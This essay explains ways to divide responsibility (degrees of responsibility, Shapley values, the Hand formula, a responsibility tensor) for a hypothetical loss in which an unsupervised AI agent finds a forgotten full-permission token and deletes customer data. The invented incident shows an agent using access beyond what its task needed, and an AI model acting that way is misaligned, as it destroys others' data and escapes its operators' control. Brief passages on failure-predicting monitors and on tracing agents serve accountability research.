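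Breaking a rule should add to someone's blame only if the rule had something to do with the harm. Suppose one engineer gives a script access to a single folder but forgets to file the approval form, while a colleague files the form and gives another script control of the whole storage system. The form wouldn't have protected any files, and the colleague put far more of them at risk. Yet if both scripts later play a part in a deletion, many people would probably blame the engineer who forgot the form, as they blamed Zoe for ignoring the phone policy.

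## Ways to calculate shares of responsibility

The Miami jurors divided the fault between George McGee and Tesla without a formula. Juries are entitled to do that, but the experiments suggest such judgements can shift for poor reasons, such as who acted last. Computer scientists, economists and judges have proposed more systematic methods, which are easiest to compare on one invented case.

In January an engineer at a software company needs a token for a two-month job. The cloud vendor's tokens grant full permissions by default, and she accepts the default because working out a narrower token would take about $100 worth of her time. The token keeps working after she finishes the job. In June a team lead connects an AI agent to the company's systems without checking what credentials it can find there. In September an operator runs the agent unsupervised. The agent finds the token and deletes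 data, which costs the company's customers $300,000. If any one of the four (vendor, engineer, team lead or operator) had acted properly, the customers would have lost nothing.

### Degrees of responsibility

The usual test for a cause is to remove one contribution at a time and check whether the harm would still have happened. This gives only a yes or a no, and it fails when there are more causes than the harm needed. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, proposes measuring a party's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change for that party's act to become decisive.

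Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, five voters would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before any one of the remaining votes could decide the result. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate had won 6–5, k would be 0, and each of the six who voted for the winner would score 1.

In the invented case, each failure was decisive as things stood, so k is 0 and all four parties score 1. Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1, so they don't show how to divide a bill, and neither does command responsibility.

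Now suppose a second engineer had left an equally powerful token in the same place, and either would have been enough. The first engineer's choice is decisive only if the second token is removed, so k is 1 and her degree falls to 1/2. The second engineer also scores 1/2, and the other three parties still score 1. The first engineer's score has halved because a colleague was careless too, even though she did nothing differently.

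The result also depends on how much investigators know. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If the model of events includes only the two throws, each scores 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy scores 0, and Suzy scores 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the model allows for Billy's perfectly aimed rock to miss. Similarly, if a log shows that the agent used the first engineer's token, then the second engineer's token did not cause this loss, although it was just as dangerous.

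In *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, Chockler (2016) reports that the measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility, but it can't account for all of their judgments. In Reuter and colleagues' log-in experiment, both employees would score 1, yet many participants named only the later one as the cause.

### The Shapley value

Economists often use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, to divide a sum of money. If the parties arrived one at a time, each would add some amount to the loss. A party's share is the average of that amount over every possible order of arrival.

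Four parties can arrive in 24 orders. Since the loss requires all four failures, no loss occurs until the last party arrives, and that party adds the whole $300,000. Each party comes last in 6 of the 24 orders, so each is assigned 1/4 of the loss, or $75,000. The order of arrival is only a device for the calculation and is unrelated to who acted in January and who acted in September.

With two engineers, there are five parties, who can arrive in 120 different orders. An engineer's arrival triggers the loss only if the vendor, team lead and operator have already arrived and the other engineer hasn't. This happens in 6 of the orders for each engineer, so each engineer gets 5% of the responsibility. The vendor, team lead and operator get 30% each.

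| Party | Degree, one token | Shapley share, one token | Degree, two tokens | Shapley share, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | 1 | 25% ($75,000) | 1/2 | 5% ($15,000) |
| Second engineer | – | – | 1/2 | 5% ($15,000) |
| Vendor | 1 | 25% ($75,000) | 1 | 30% ($90,000) |
| Team lead | 1 | 25% ($75,000) | 1 | 30% ($90,000) |
| Operator | 1 | 25% ($75,000) | 1 | 30% ($90,000) |

The two measures treat the engineers so differently because the degree of responsibility depends only on the smallest set of changes that would make an act decisive, while the Shapley value depends on every combination of parties. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes this comparison and adds that degrees are meant to be comparable between incidents, whereas Shapley shares only rank the parties within a single incident.

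The Shapley value does avoid an old legal problem. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) describes two people who carelessly light separate fires, which merge and burn down a house. Either fire would have been enough, so the usual test would excuse both people, and it would excuse both engineers for the same reason. The Shapley value gives each engineer a positive share, but the result is still odd because two careless engineers together owe $30,000, less than half of what one careless engineer owed alone. The vendor also owes $15,000 more, although its conduct is the same.

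The shares also depend on who counts as a party. The engineer, team lead and operator work for one company, which would normally pay their shares, so in the one-token case the company would owe $225,000 and the vendor $75,000. But if we treat the company as a single party from the start, there are only two necessary parties, and each owes $150,000. The formula doesn't determine which version is right, so a vendor's lawyer would have good reason to name as many careless employees as possible.

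The method is more informative when a loss happens in stages. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses an English case, *Webb v Barclays Bank*. Mrs Webb, whose leg was already weak from polio, fell on her employer's badly maintained forecourt. A hospital trust then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The court valued the fall at £53,945 and the amputation at another £112,008. The bank had to bear all of the first sum because the trust had nothing to do with the fall. The amputation resulted from both failures, so a plain Shapley value would split the second sum equally. The court instead put 25% on the bank and 75% on the trust, because it considered the trust "much more responsible" for the amputation. In total, the bank bore £81,947 and the trust £84,006.

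Missing backups often create a similar second stage. Suppose a proper backup would have limited the loss in the invented case to $100,000. The original four parties would owe $25,000 each for that part. Whoever skipped the backup would share the other $200,000 with them, at $40,000 each. In total, the four would owe $65,000 each and the fifth would owe $40,000.

### Why neither measures fault

The judges in *Webb* based the 25% and 75% shares on their opinion of how the bank and the doctors had behaved. Ferey and Dehez treat such percentages as weights added to the Shapley value, and compare the result to a two-step method in the American Law Institute's restatement of the law on apportionment. In that method, a court first divides the loss into parts by cause, then assigns percentages of responsibility within each part.

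In the invented case there is only one part, so the first step has no effect. When every failure is necessary, any division of the $300,000 is possible, depending on the weights. The calculation therefore settles the case only for someone who already believes that equal causes deserve equal shares, and anyone else has to judge the conduct, as the Miami jury did.

Neither measure accounts for that conduct. Suppose the engineer had asked her manager in March to delete the token, and the team lead had ignored a written warning in June. If the loss still could not have happened without all four parties, each would still score 1 and owe $75,000. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions, and they suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure.

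They do offer a second measure, the degree of blame, which accounts for what a person knew or should have known before acting. It is the average of the person's degree of responsibility over all the situations that seemed possible, weighted by how likely each one was. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. For the same reason, an engineer who could foresee only a tiny chance of disaster has a tiny degree of blame, even if her token turns out to be decisive.

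But that measure would be the same whether a narrower token cost $100 or $100,000. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, account for cost by multiplying the amount by which someone's act raised the probability of harm by (N − c)/N, where c is the extra cost of acting differently and N controls how much cost matters. With c at $100, an N of $1,000 reduces the engineer's blame by a tenth, and an N of $200 cuts it in half. The right N depends on the situation, and the formula gives no way to find it.

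Friedenberg and Halpern's paper is more useful for answering the excuse that somebody else would have caused the harm anyway. Suppose a hundred fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if ten of them overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so his own choice makes almost no difference and his individual blame is close to zero. Friedenberg and Halpern first ask how blameworthy the group is, given how hard it would have been for its members to coordinate, and then divide that blame using the Shapley value. The two engineers could make the same excuse, each pointing to the other's token. Coordination would have been easy for them, since a company rule that tokens must expire would have covered both tokens.

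### The Hand formula, applied by date

Judge Learned Hand proposed a simpler way to weigh a risk against the burden of preventing it in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour after a tug's deckhand and another company's harbourmaster had checked its lines carelessly. It drifted into a tanker's propeller, sprang a leak and sank. The barge's attendant had left 21 hours earlier. If he had been on board, he would have noticed the leak, and nearby tugs could have used their pumps to keep the barge afloat.

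Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L. The court decided that the owner should have had someone on board during working hours. It made the owner bear a third of the damage from the sinking and none of the damage from the collision, which an attendant could not have prevented. The tug's owner and the harbourmaster's employer split the rest equally. The Shapley value would also divide the sinking damage into equal thirds if each of the three failures was necessary for the sinking.

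Hand also noted that the risk and the damage "vary with the place and time". A barge needs more attention in a storm or a crowded harbour. An access decision should likewise get a separate calculation for each date on which someone could have changed it.

This calculation assumes that a narrower token would have prevented the whole loss. In January only simple scripts use the company's systems, and a sensible engineer might put the chance of a $300,000 loss at 0.01% a month. Over the two months of the job, the expected loss is 0.0001 × 2 × $300,000, or $60. A narrower token would cost $100, so she can defend choosing the broader one. After the company introduces the agent in June, the chance rises to 1% a month and the expected loss to $3,000 a month.

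| Decision | Cost of the precaution | Expected loss it would prevent | Careless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: make a broad token for two months | $100 | $60 | No |
| January: make a broad token that will last a year | $100 | $360 | Yes |
| June: leave the token in place for another month | $100 at most | $3,000 | Yes |

The engineer's decision to create the broad token was therefore defensible, but leaving it in place was careless. Whoever could have withdrawn it by June is responsible for that carelessness. That may be the team lead or a manager who inherited the account, as command responsibility would suggest.

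The lack of an expiry date on the engineer's token weakens her defence. Even at January's low risk, the token adds $30 of expected loss a month, or $360 over twelve months, and the total passes the narrower token's $100 cost early in the fourth month. She may have expected someone to delete the token in March, but the narrower one was still worth its cost in January if there was more than about a 13% chance that nobody would and that the token would last the year. Permissions outlast the job often enough that the chance was probably higher than that. If the vendor let customers set an expiry date, her worst mistake was probably leaving it blank, since filling it in would have taken a minute and removed $300 of the $360.

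The vendor's calculation differs because one decision affects many customers. If 1,000 customers hold such tokens at January's low risk, their expected losses total $30,000 a month. Spending $100,000 on ready-made narrow tokens that prevent those losses would pay for itself in less than four months.

All of this rests on probabilities that I made up, and a real court would also have to guess.

The January verdict is sensitive to the risk estimate. If the true risk was 0.02% a month, the expected loss over two months becomes $120 and the engineer was careless. Fischhoff's experiments suggest that hindsight alone could inflate an estimate that much. The June verdict is much less sensitive, because the monthly risk would have to be thirty times lower before leaving the token alone made sense. Courts and companies can trust the formula more when a large error in the estimate wouldn't change the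 answer. Estimates may also improve, for example by resampling an agent's decisions as Anthropic did after its cyber tests.

The formula shows whether someone was careless, but it doesn't produce shares. Using the ratios as weights would make the team lead, who ignored a $3,000 risk, pay far more than the engineer, who ignored a $360 one. The amounts they owe would then depend directly on every guess used to calculate the ratios.

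Dividing the loss can also weaken the incentive to take care. If the engineer expected to pay only a quarter of any loss, the $360 would fall to $90, and the $100 precaution would no longer seem worth it to her. Ferey and Dehez acknowledge that the Shapley value doesn't necessarily give the best incentives, and that in some models the parties would have to pay more than the total loss. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* reaches the opposite conclusion, essentially because the victim gets full compensation, so the answer seems to depend on the model. Employees rarely pay such sums themselves anyway.

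### The responsibility tensor

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a system for AI agents that tries to combine causation and foresight. It defines a party's causal contribution as how much the probability of harm would fall if that party's relevant decisions were removed and everything else stayed the same. It multiplies this by 1 if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm and by 0 if not. Each party's share is proportional to the result, and any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or monitoring.

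The "responsibility tensor" of Hu and colleagues is a table with three dimensions: the party, the harm and the kind of responsibility, such as legal or professional. Each kind has a weight, and adding up a party's weighted entries gives its overall share. Hu and colleagues leave the choice of weights to whoever governs the system.

The proposal has some good features. It judges foresight by what a reasonably informed person in the same role should have expected, so a team lead can't avoid blame by never checking credentials. It also asks the parties to record the weights before deployment, when nobody yet knows which weights would favour them.

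However, it is incomplete as a way of calculating shares. In the invented case, removing any one party prevents the loss, so all four have the same causal contribution. If the engineer could not have foreseen the harm in January, her share is zero and the other three must have equal shares. But the definitions do not determine how large those shares are. They allow a third each, which leaves nothing for institutions, or a fifth each, which leaves two-fifths.

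The result is worse with two interchangeable tokens, because removing either engineer's decision leaves the probability of harm unchanged. Each engineer then has a causal contribution of zero, and neither bears any responsibility. Hu and colleagues include a rule that complexity must not let foreseeable contributors escape responsibility, but it covers only parties whose contribution is above zero. The yes-or-no treatment of foresight is also crude, because someone who ignored three warnings gets the same factor as someone who could only just have been expected to see the danger. The calculation also leaves out the cost of precautions.

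The experiments don't fill these gaps. The researchers trained monitors on records of agents' runs in four sets of test tasks, and the monitors predicted much better than chance whether an unfinished run was about to fail. Such predictions are useful for stopping an agent in time, but they don't identify who caused the failure. In the worked example, an agent browsing the web makes a misdirected search and then goes to Google. The paper links the first step to the developer of one of the agent's skills and the second to the platform's operator, but gives no numerical shares. The engineer also made her decision in January, while a monitor like this would start only when the agent runs in September.

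The paper's conditions for deployment are more relevant to old decisions. They include documenting how the components depend on one another and what each party must do. Another condition, testing every combination of components that might be active together, is unrealistic for a large system, since twenty tools that can all run together have more than a million possible combinations.

### The records any method needs

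Every method here requires working out what would have happened if one person had acted differently on a particular date. That is impossible if nobody knows who made the token or why. Investigators could answer most of these questions with five short records.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Owner | Who could have narrowed or withdrawn the token on each date |
| Reason | Which job the token was for, and so how much access it needed |
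| Expiry | How long the person who made it expected the risk to last |
| Reviews | Who checked the token, when, and what they found |
| Handovers | Who took over the duty to withdraw it, and what the previous owner told them |

The owner and the handovers determine who belongs in the calculation. The reason and the expiry date matter most for the Hand formula, because they distinguish a two-month risk from a twelve-month one. Reviews show what people knew, which affects both foresight and blame. Without a log of which token the agent used, investigators can't tell one engineer's contribution from the other's.

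When an agent harms outsiders, even the first step, identifying who runs it, can be difficult. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the victim can see what the agent did but not whose account it runs on, while the company hosting the model can see the account but not the harm. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its systems, but nothing in the traffic identified OpenAI. The two companies discovered the link only when their separate investigations connected.

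Chocron and colleagues propose planting a distinctive phrase in something the agent will read, such as an unusual reference number in a support message. The hosting company then searches a short period of its logs for the phrase and finds the account. Someone has to plant the phrase before the agent has finished reading, so the method suits a long campaign better than a nine-second deletion. It also identifies only the account, so finding out who gave the agent its access, and when, still requires the records of the company that holds the account.

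These records are easiest to write when someone grants the access, because that person knows the answers. The engineer could also add a sentence on why she thought a broad token was safe for two months. If the token later causes a loss, her note would be some of the only evidence of how the risk looked before anyone knew the outcome.
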